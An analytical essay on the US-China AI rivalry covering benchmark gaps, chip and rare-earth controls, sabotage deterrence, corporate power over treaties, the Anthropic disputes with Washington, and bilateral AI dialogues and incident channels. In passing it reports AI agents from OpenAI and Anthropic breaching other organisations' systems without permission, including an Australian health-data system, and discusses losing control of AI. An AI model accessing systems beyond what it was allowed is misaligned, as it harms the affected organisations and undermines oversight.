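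American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures exclude Chinese state funding and don't show what the money bought. China leads in energy infrastructure, which data centres need and which takes years to build.

Comparisons of the models themselves disagree the most. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index, and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including some non-public ones, and compared the results with the developer's own. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a record low gap in October.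 Two months later, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), citing the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Period or date | Source | Best Chinese model compared with the American frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch AI | Seven months behind on average, ranging from four to 14 |
| April 2026 | The Next Web, from Stanford's index | 2.7% behind |
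| May 2026 | CAISI's own tests | About eight months behind |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek's tests, as CAISI reads them | About two months behind |
| October 2026 | China Daily | About 3% behind |
| December 2026 | 祁 | 47 points against 65 |

When most models have nearly solved a test, a 3% difference in scores may hide a large difference in ability. Stanford HAI itself warns that the reliability of benchmarks is increasingly in question. The change between October and December was also partly due to changes in the tests. In late October, Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research and more non-public questions. China's top model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. The entrepreneur thinks the revision exposed a gap that older tests had missed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*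 (2026), which reports a joint British and American test, supports this reading. It found that an earlier Kimi model performed well below the frontier on hacking tasks.

The gap on difficult work is therefore probably larger than the spring headlines suggested. These tests do not cover models that companies have not released. They also do not measure how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which depends on compute.

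### Why a small gap is not a balance

The balance of power in AI is not stable if the lead keeps changing, even when models are closely matched. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 analysts thought Kimi K3 could narrow the gap within weeks. By December no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis ranking. The first SALT agreements took two and a half years to negotiate, which was tolerable because missile forces also took years to build. If an AI treaty took that long, the balance of power it was based on would change several times before anyone signed it.

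Governments also cannot clearly see how AI power is distributed. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4, but estimates of how far it lags behind the leading models range from two to eight months. Estimates for unreleased models must be less reliable. A cautious government will plan for a rival that is stronger than it looks, as American officials did in the late 1950s, when they feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.

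The belief that the winner takes all makes these uncertainties dangerous. If AI systems soon do most of the work of building their successors, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it. 祁 suggests that this process, recursive self-improvement, may be one reason the United States is pulling away again. The winner-takes-all belief affects policy whether or not it is true. In the repeated game of the previous section, it raises the payoff a state expects from racing while the others hold back, so each state needs more patience to hold back itself. It also makes a near-tie more frightening, since either side could still win everything.

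A treaty would normally be the remedy, but shifting power undermines treaties. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why two states fight when both know the facts and would prefer a deal. One answer is the commitment problem. A rising state would like to promise not to use its future strength to demand better terms, but once it is strong, it has no reason to keep the promise and nobody can force it to. The declining state knows this and may prefer a confrontation while it is still ahead.

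In a hypothetical example, two states divide benefits worth 100 a year for two years. The leader can force a confrontation now, perhaps with a total technology embargo. It would then get 75 a year, and each side would lose 10 once, leaving the leader with 2 × 75 − 10 = 140. If the leader waits, the rival overtakes it, and a confrontation in the second year would get the leader only 20. The rival could then get 80 − 10 = 70 by force, so it would never concede more than 30. Even if the rival hands over all 100 in the first year, the leader gets at most 100 + 30 = 130, so it confronts the rival now.

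Both would have done better with a split of 72 to 28 in each year, which would have given the leader 144 instead of 140 and the rival 56 instead of 40. They cannot reach this deal because the rival cannot commit to keeping it in the second year.

The result changes if conflict is more damaging. If each side would lose 30, confrontation is worth only 120 to the leader, and the rival would concede up to 50 in the second year, so a deal is possible. Nuclear weapons make an open war over AI this damaging. Export controls are much less so, and states are still tempted to use them early. A state that expects to pull ahead also has difficulty making credible promises. An American president could offer to hold back while the country owns most of the world's AI chips, but could not guarantee that the next president would leave them idle.

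### Chips, minerals and distillation

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese firms could still rent the same chips in other countries, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Sellers also face additional licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the measure as an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a rule into force before it considers comments.

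Early signs suggest that the rule will slow Chinese AI developers. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI may have to delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, into 2027. This evidence comes from unnamed sources. The companies are also adapting. In November, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says matches others three or four times its size.

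The United States has also loosened its controls at times. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than it could previously sell there. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule capped these sales at half the volume sold to American customers. Exporters must also show that the sales will not reduce the chip capacity available to those customers, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against loosening the controls. It estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. An H200 has about the same rated processing power as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the processing power of Huawei's entire output for 2026.

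Supporters answer that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after Nvidia's official exports paused.

Diplomacy also affects how strictly officials apply the controls. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. Flexible controls are useful in bargaining, but they give China little reason to believe that American restraint would last.

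China's slower response is to replace the imports. Huawei has relied heavily on foreign components, and Epoch AI assumes the company will exhaust its stockpile in 2026. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, and its chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

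Rare earths give China a faster way to apply pressure. Manufacturers need these metals for magnets and chip-making equipment, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In October 2025 Beijing announced licensing rules that covered even foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and said it would review uses in advanced chips case by case. It suspended the rules for a year after Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of that month.

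China and the United States can therefore do each other serious economic damage, which looks a little like the mutual vulnerability of the Cold War. But neither Cold War superpower could escape the other's missiles, whereas China and the United States both expect to become less dependent on each other. China is building its own chip industry, and the United States is paying for mines and refineries. Each has reason to apply pressure while the other still depends on it.

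The dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is about knowledge rather than hardware. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts said this was not the only explanation for China's progress and pointed to efficient engineering. The best evidence that distillation matters is The Business Times' report that GLM-5.5 was already late before the new chip rule, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation.

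How much restraint the United States can safely exercise depends partly on where Chinese AI capability comes from. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide it into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress depends mostly on American models, it would slow as well, and a pause would be safer than a lead of seven or eight months suggests. If it is mostly homegrown, China could overtake the United States. Blocking distillation widens the gap now, but it also forces Chinese firms to rely on their own methods, as 祁 observes, so a later American pause might slow them less.

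### Deterrence by sabotage

If states can't trust each other's promises, they might rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state close to a decisive AI advantage would alarm its rivals, because it might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Expecting this, no state would try to gain such an advantage. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The possible attacks range from covert cyber operations that spoil a training run to physical strikes on data centres. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that governments explain the steps of escalation to each other in advance and build data centres away from cities.

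The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government must act on a forecast. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips and data centres are poor signs of progress because a breakthrough in methods may need no new buildings. As the Horinger estimate illustrates, satellite images show roughly how much computing a site can do, but not what its chips are computing. AI capability also rises gradually, so there is no obvious point at which to strike.

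Even a well-timed attack might achieve little, since developers can copy a model to other sites and repair the damage within months. And a nuclear-armed government might not treat a missile strike on its largest data centre as a limited act.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information and that the alternatives are worse. This is persuasive for the largest projects. They employ thousands of people and use as much electricity as a city, so spies have many ways to learn about them, and a developer who suspects that an attack is coming has some reason for caution. The reply is less convincing for smaller projects that rely on better algorithms, the approach Chinese laboratories have used to compete so far. The threat of sabotage could still help create institutions. Two governments that each fear a mistaken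 attack have a reason to accept some inspection, much as the fear of accidental war led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

### Can a dominant state found institutions alone?

Some scholars think that unequal power between states can help them cooperate. Charles Kindleberger, in *The World in Depression* (1973), blamed the length of the 1930s slump on the lack of a leading state willing to keep markets open and lend in a crisis. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains that a leading state might also bind itself to rules, because rules made at the height of its power can protect its interests after that power fades. Weaker states accept these rules because the leader accepts limits too. The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty date from years of American superiority.

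The United States could offer AI chips in exchange for inspection, as it offered help with nuclear energy under Atoms for Peace. The Biden administration tried something similar in January 2025 with a rule that sorted countries into three groups and tied access to chips to security standards. The Trump administration announced that May, before most of the requirements applied, that it would rescind the rule. The scheme therefore failed the most basic test of institutionalization, which is surviving a change of government.

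The United States now uses the same power with less self-restraint. The November 2026 rule requires foreign data centres to check their customers, which is a kind of verification, but Washington alone wrote the rule and can change it. The nearest thing to a founding effort is the non-binding Pax Silica declaration of December 2025, in which the United States and partners including Japan and South Korea promised to cooperate on AI supply chains. Three months earlier, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had told the UN that the United States rejects centralised international control of AI.

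Kindleberger's and Ikenberry's arguments require a leader that wants to lead, so none of this refutes them. But even a willing United States would mostly attract countries that need its chips. Limits on frontier AI also require China's participation, and China would probably see an American proposal the way the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

### What middle powers can do

Other governments have to choose their position while this contest continues. Middle powers such as Japan, India, Britain and the larger EU states have money and expertise but little compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5% of the world's compute by 2031, China 15% and the remaining countries outside the United States 11%. Europe and those other countries would together have about as much as China, but they would struggle to act together, and American companies will be major users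 of many of the data centres on their territory.

Most countries have aligned with the United States because it controls the supply of the best chips. This gives them access to the chips, but the terms can change quickly, as Malaysia and Singapore learned in November. The Business Times reports that Malaysia plans to warn its data centres about companies on US blacklists, and that Asian operators are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones.

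Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly protect governments against losing access to AI. In July, CAISI (2026) judged Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. A government that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't need permission to keep using it, but it still needs chips and depends on a Chinese company's willingness to publish the next version.

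A few middle powers supply chip technology that both the United States and China need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean firms supply much of the high-bandwidth memory, and the chipmaker TSMC is in Taiwan. ABC News reports that American lawmakers have proposed compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, which shows how much American controls depend on these countries. Together, the middle powers could make their cooperation conditional on inspection or on limits that apply to both rivals. But Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all rely on the United States for defence, so they are more likely to use this leverage to gain a say in the rules than to block an American project.

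## How does the power of private companies weaken agreements between states?

Comparisons of national AI power count chips and models that mostly belong to companies. Matthijs Maas's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) is a book of more than 600 pages on how international rules for AI might fit together. In his review essay, Chesterman criticises it for barely touching on the shift of power from governments to companies. Maas writes about what "we" should do, and Chesterman found the word more than 400 times. Chesterman objects that it lumps together governments and companies that have different powers and little reason to use them for a common end.

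A few companies decide which AI systems to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release them, though governments still have power over markets, infrastructure, chips and the companies themselves. If Chesterman is right, Washington and Beijing could be evenly matched, meet every month and still fail to deliver what they promised each other.

### Promises about somebody else's conduct

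In 1972 the American and Soviet governments limited missiles that their own armed forces operated, and each could order its officers to comply. A cap on the size of AI training runs would apply to data centres that companies own, so each government that signed would have to pass a law, give a regulator the power to enforce it, and find out whether the companies obeyed. The agreement could fail at any of these stages even if the leaders who signed it intended to comply.

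UN members faced this difficulty in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. They adopted it without a vote in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future (Euronews, 2024). Chesterman contrasts two of its clauses. In one, governments committed to ensuring by 2030 that their laws on digital technology are "compliant with obligations under international law, including international human rights law". In the other, they only called on technology companies and developers to "respect international human rights and principles".

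Neither clause is legally binding, but governments agreed to follow the first, while companies never agreed to follow the second. This is partly because companies don't sign UN documents, and treaties usually bind them only through national law. Each government must therefore decide whether to turn the second clause's call to companies into law, and for most governments the leading developers are foreign companies.

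Even a government that legislates in good faith can end up in breach. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a limit applies to five companies and each has a 5% chance per year of breaking it before its government can react. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all five comply for three years is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%, so the country is more likely than not to break the agreement in that time. Its rival can't easily tell whether the government lost control of a company or deliberately allowed the breach. If the rival answers any breach with permanent retaliation, cooperation ends even though neither government wanted to cheat. Competition probably makes this worse, because a company that gains from a breach gives the others a reason to follow. Such an agreement needs a way to investigate and correct breaches before anyone retaliates.

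A treaty can work even when private companies own the industry it regulates. American chemical manufacturers supported ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, partly because it restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. AI companies have no comparable commercial reason to support a treaty with inspections.

### Money, information and lobbying

A regulator that wants to know what an unreleased model can do usually has to ask the developer. In March 2026 the London research institute Chatham House argued that governments lack the computing power, expertise and legal authority to find out for themselves, so they depend on what companies report and on access that companies grant voluntarily. The industry also has much more money, according to Chatham House's figures.

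| Spending | Amount | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies, worldwide | $527 billion | 2026, industry estimate |
| EU funds to implement and enforce the AI Act | €1 billion | Law finalised in 2024 |
| Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute | £100 million | Two years, announced in 2023 |
| Digital industry lobbying in Brussels | $175 million | 2025 |

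At this rate, the cloud companies would spend the British institute's two-year budget in a little over two hours. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the companies spend most of their money on buildings and equipment. An aviation regulator can ground an unsafe plane without an aircraft maker's budget, but it needs access to the plane and engineers who understand it.

Access is a particular problem with American models. US government testers could examine DeepSeek V4 without its developer's help because anyone can download it, but for unreleased American models they have relied on agreements with the companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave a federal standards agency access to major models from two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, before and after release. The agreements did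 not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they did not cover other frontier companies. A government that can't check its own companies can't give other governments much assurance about them.

Companies also try to influence the rules. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels grew by more than half in the four years to 2025. According to Chesterman, technology companies increasingly accept the need for regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. Governments sometimes argue for what companies want. France and Germany successfully pressed for the EU's AI Act to have weaker rules on foundation models, the large models on which developers build many products, because they feared for European competitiveness. In such cases it is hard to tell whether companies have captured a government or the government is pursuing its own industrial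 policy.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

The American attempt to test models before release is equally uncertain. In May 2026 the White House shared a draft executive order with companies, asking developers to submit certain frontier models for government review at least 90 days before release. On 21 May President Trump postponed the order, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

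Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the order. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for the delay. Trump, quoted by PYMNTS, said his reason was that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* notes that the review period fell from 90 days to 30. The cut could exceed 60 days, because 90 had been a minimum and 30 became a maximum. The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers give the government access for "up to 30 days" before they release a model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which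 models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Participation is voluntary, and the testing provisions expressly do not authorize mandatory licensing.

The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws, but the Treasury, which leads it, had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

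Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that US officials had finalised the tests by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not published the framework on 10 September. There are good reasons to keep some hacking tests secret, but other governments can't build common standards on criteria they can't see.

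This episode only partly supports the view that companies blocked regulation. OpenAI reportedly backed the draft, so the industry was divided, and even the draft would not have created a licensing regime. Trump might also have weakened the order without pressure from companies, since he was already worried about losing ground to China. Rivalry with China is also the companies' most useful argument against regulation, so their influence and the distribution of power between states are hard to separate as explanations.

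### Two confrontations with Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used much stronger powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for every customer within about a day to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

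The June executive order included no way to stop a release, so officials turned to export control law. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this move unprecedented because officials applied rules on transfers of sensitive technology to the mere use of a model. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal authority plausible, even though he had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a separate case against the Pentagon.

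The freeze also affected American allies. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told the newspaper that export controls were poorly suited to the purpose, since allies were supposed to use such models for cyber defence.

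As with chip controls, one government held this power alone and used it so unpredictably that other countries can't plan around it. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 also covered the weights of certain advanced closed models (the numbers a model learns in training), but the Trump administration dropped it. In June 2026 the Trump administration instead used export control law against a single company.

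In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the company was the side that wanted limits on how its AI model, Claude, could be used. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains that the Defense Department sought to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage.

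The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department also required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block military uses that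 the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

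The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier, but it doesn't make Anthropic drop its two conditions. Those conditions don't bind the government either, because it can buy from another developer. States have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN weapons treaty since 2014, but Chesterman observes that the states most able to use them have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. Anthropic's terms covered a small part of the same subject, but only for one product and one customer. A foreign government could not rely on them, because they would end with the contract. If the ruling stands, developers will also know that they can lose defence work by setting stricter limits than the Pentagon wants.

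These cases fit Chesterman's division of powers better than the simpler claim that companies have overtaken states. The American government can cut off a supplier or take a model off the market in a day. But it has no comparable process for learning what companies are developing and holding all of them to one rule, which a lasting agreement with another state would require.

### Do Chinese companies fit the account?

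If weak control over companies were the main obstacle, China should find it easier than the United States to accept international rules. Chatham House argues that private companies make the most consequential decisions, except in the case of "China's state-directed AI labs", but it gives no evidence that these labs are state-directed. Chinese developers also have ordinary commercial problems, such as Moonshot's dependence on rented chips and Z.AI's delayed model. Beijing may leave such matters to managers and still overrule them when it wants to, but outsiders cannot easily see how often it does.

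Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and it doesn't describe China as readier to accept binding rules. A government can object to such inspections however tightly it controls its companies. Chatham House also attributes the American position to the state's interests, arguing that Washington has no incentive to restrain its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses. Better control over companies would therefore remove only one of the obstacles to an agreement.

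Once a company has published a model's weights, neither its government nor an international body can recall every copy. A rule would therefore have to apply before publication, when outsiders know least about the model.

The two governments would also have different reasons to doubt each other's excuses for a company's breach. If American officials believe that Beijing directs its laboratories, they will treat any Chinese company's breach as a decision by the state. Chinese officials, who saw Anthropic withdraw two models within about a day of receiving a letter, have little reason to believe that Washington can't control its companies.

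## What have the United States and China agreed about AI, and how durable is it?

The United States and China have a shared position on AI and nuclear weapons, a dialogue that restarted within their trade talks, a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, and an understanding on military AI known publicly mainly through one American official. They have no treaty on AI, and none of these arrangements creates legal duties. Most date from 2026, so the only evidence of their durability is their design and the few disputes they have already survived.

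### From Geneva to Beijing

After a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, the governments of Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on AI, according to Fudan University. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed its risks and global governance. They issued no joint statement and agreed on no project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, judge that the meeting stalled and recommend that both countries send senior officials together with technical experts.

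The presidents achieved more than the delegations. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Chinese state television (央视新闻) still cited this statement in October 2026, in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* ("A turning point for Chinese and American AI?").

The nuclear part is the clearest commitment the two countries have made on AI, because it concerns a single decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify that the other is complying, since neither will let the other examine its nuclear command system. But the commitment may not need much verification, because few leaders would want to let a machine make that decision. A state would be most tempted to do so if it feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack, since an automatic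 system could still retaliate.

The Geneva talks had no follow-up for two years. Then President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

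Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' official summaries of the summit and finds a "mutually useful ambiguity". Washington's focused on deals and Beijing's on a doctrine, and although both claimed stability, they meant different things by it. Such ambiguity makes it easier to start a dialogue but postpones the argument over its purpose.

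### What the two governments created in September

The first exchange took place in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides, according to 央视新闻. China's commerce ministry called it their "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first only within the trade talks, because the two sides had already met in Geneva more than two years earlier.

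On 20 September Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI.

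| Point | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
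| Change of term | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | Not on the list |

The passages are so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording together. The difference in names may be harmless, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But the term usually means a system far more capable than any human, and very few incidents would involve such a system. A working channel needs a definition of the events it covers, and neither list includes one.

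Beijing's list also includes an agreement that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, so an accident with a military AI system could fall under both arrangements or neither.

On 10 November Bessent described Washington's aims for the dialogue, saying he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list these topics, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. American officials would also have to decide how much they could share about testing, since the White House had not published its own framework for testing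 frontier models by September.

Trump's support for the project is uncertain. He agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed that the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

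### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview, in which Bessent described the understanding in three ways:

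- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are different rules. Suppose a commander orders a swarm of drones to destroy an air-defence network, and the drones choose their own targets. The third rule allows this because a human launched the operation, so an army could follow that rule and still automate most of the killing. The first rule forbids it if choosing a target counts as a military decision. Whether the second forbids it depends on what "autonomous" and "major" mean.

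Human involvement also does not guarantee human judgement. In September CNN reported that an American military intelligence system had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. According to 央视新闻, which retold the story, American forces had begun preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the intelligence and found that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot. People were involved at every stage, so a boarding without the officer's check would still have complied with all three of Bessent's versions.

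The two governments do not appear to have published a joint text of the understanding, so they would have no agreed wording to consult if they later disagreed about a weapon. Beijing does not appear to have issued its own account of it either. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how it would work. The understanding would cover far more than the Lima statement, but what China has accepted is much less certain.

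### Five tests of durability

Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but it is not publicly known who would answer the incident channel. Both are economic officials, and neither runs a body that tests AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the problem is structural, because neither government has an institution that combines the ability to evaluate models with authority over national security, knowledge of industrial policy and diplomatic coordination. Even willing officials would have to assemble a team from several agencies.

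Earlier channels failed because no one answered. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

It is unclear whether the AI channel is operating. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, said on a CCTV News programme in early October that, as he understood it, the channel was already running. But in November Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up.

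Neither government has said which incidents would require a warning. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A hypothetical example shows why the threshold matters so much. An AI agent from China breaks into an American power company's network. American officials think there is a 30% chance that Beijing ordered it and a 70% chance that it was an accident. Suppose that after an accident Beijing would send a warning 80% of the time, and that after a deliberate attack it would send a false reassurance 20% of the time. If a warning arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

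0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 10%.

If none arrives, the chance rises to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%.

The channel therefore makes silence informative, but this is useful only if both sides agree on which events they must report. If Beijing stayed silent because it thought an event too small to report, American officials would become more suspicious for no good reason. If an attacker were as likely as the victim of an accident to send a reassuring message, the message would leave the estimate at 30% and the channel would add no information.

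A government also cannot report an incident it does not know about. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government health-data system without permission. OpenAI noticed only in August and informed Australia on 10 September, according to CCTV News (央视新闻). If the system had been Chinese and Washington had depended on OpenAI to learn of the incident, it could not have told Beijing for almost three months. Lim and Kok note that the proposed system does not include the private sector, although OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had discussed something like a "red telephone" between the two countries.

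The published texts create no duties after an alert. The sender does not have to share technical records, shut down the system or answer questions, and the receiver does not have to wait before retaliating. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what a notification would contain. Even a short promise to reply within a few hours would give officials something to practise.

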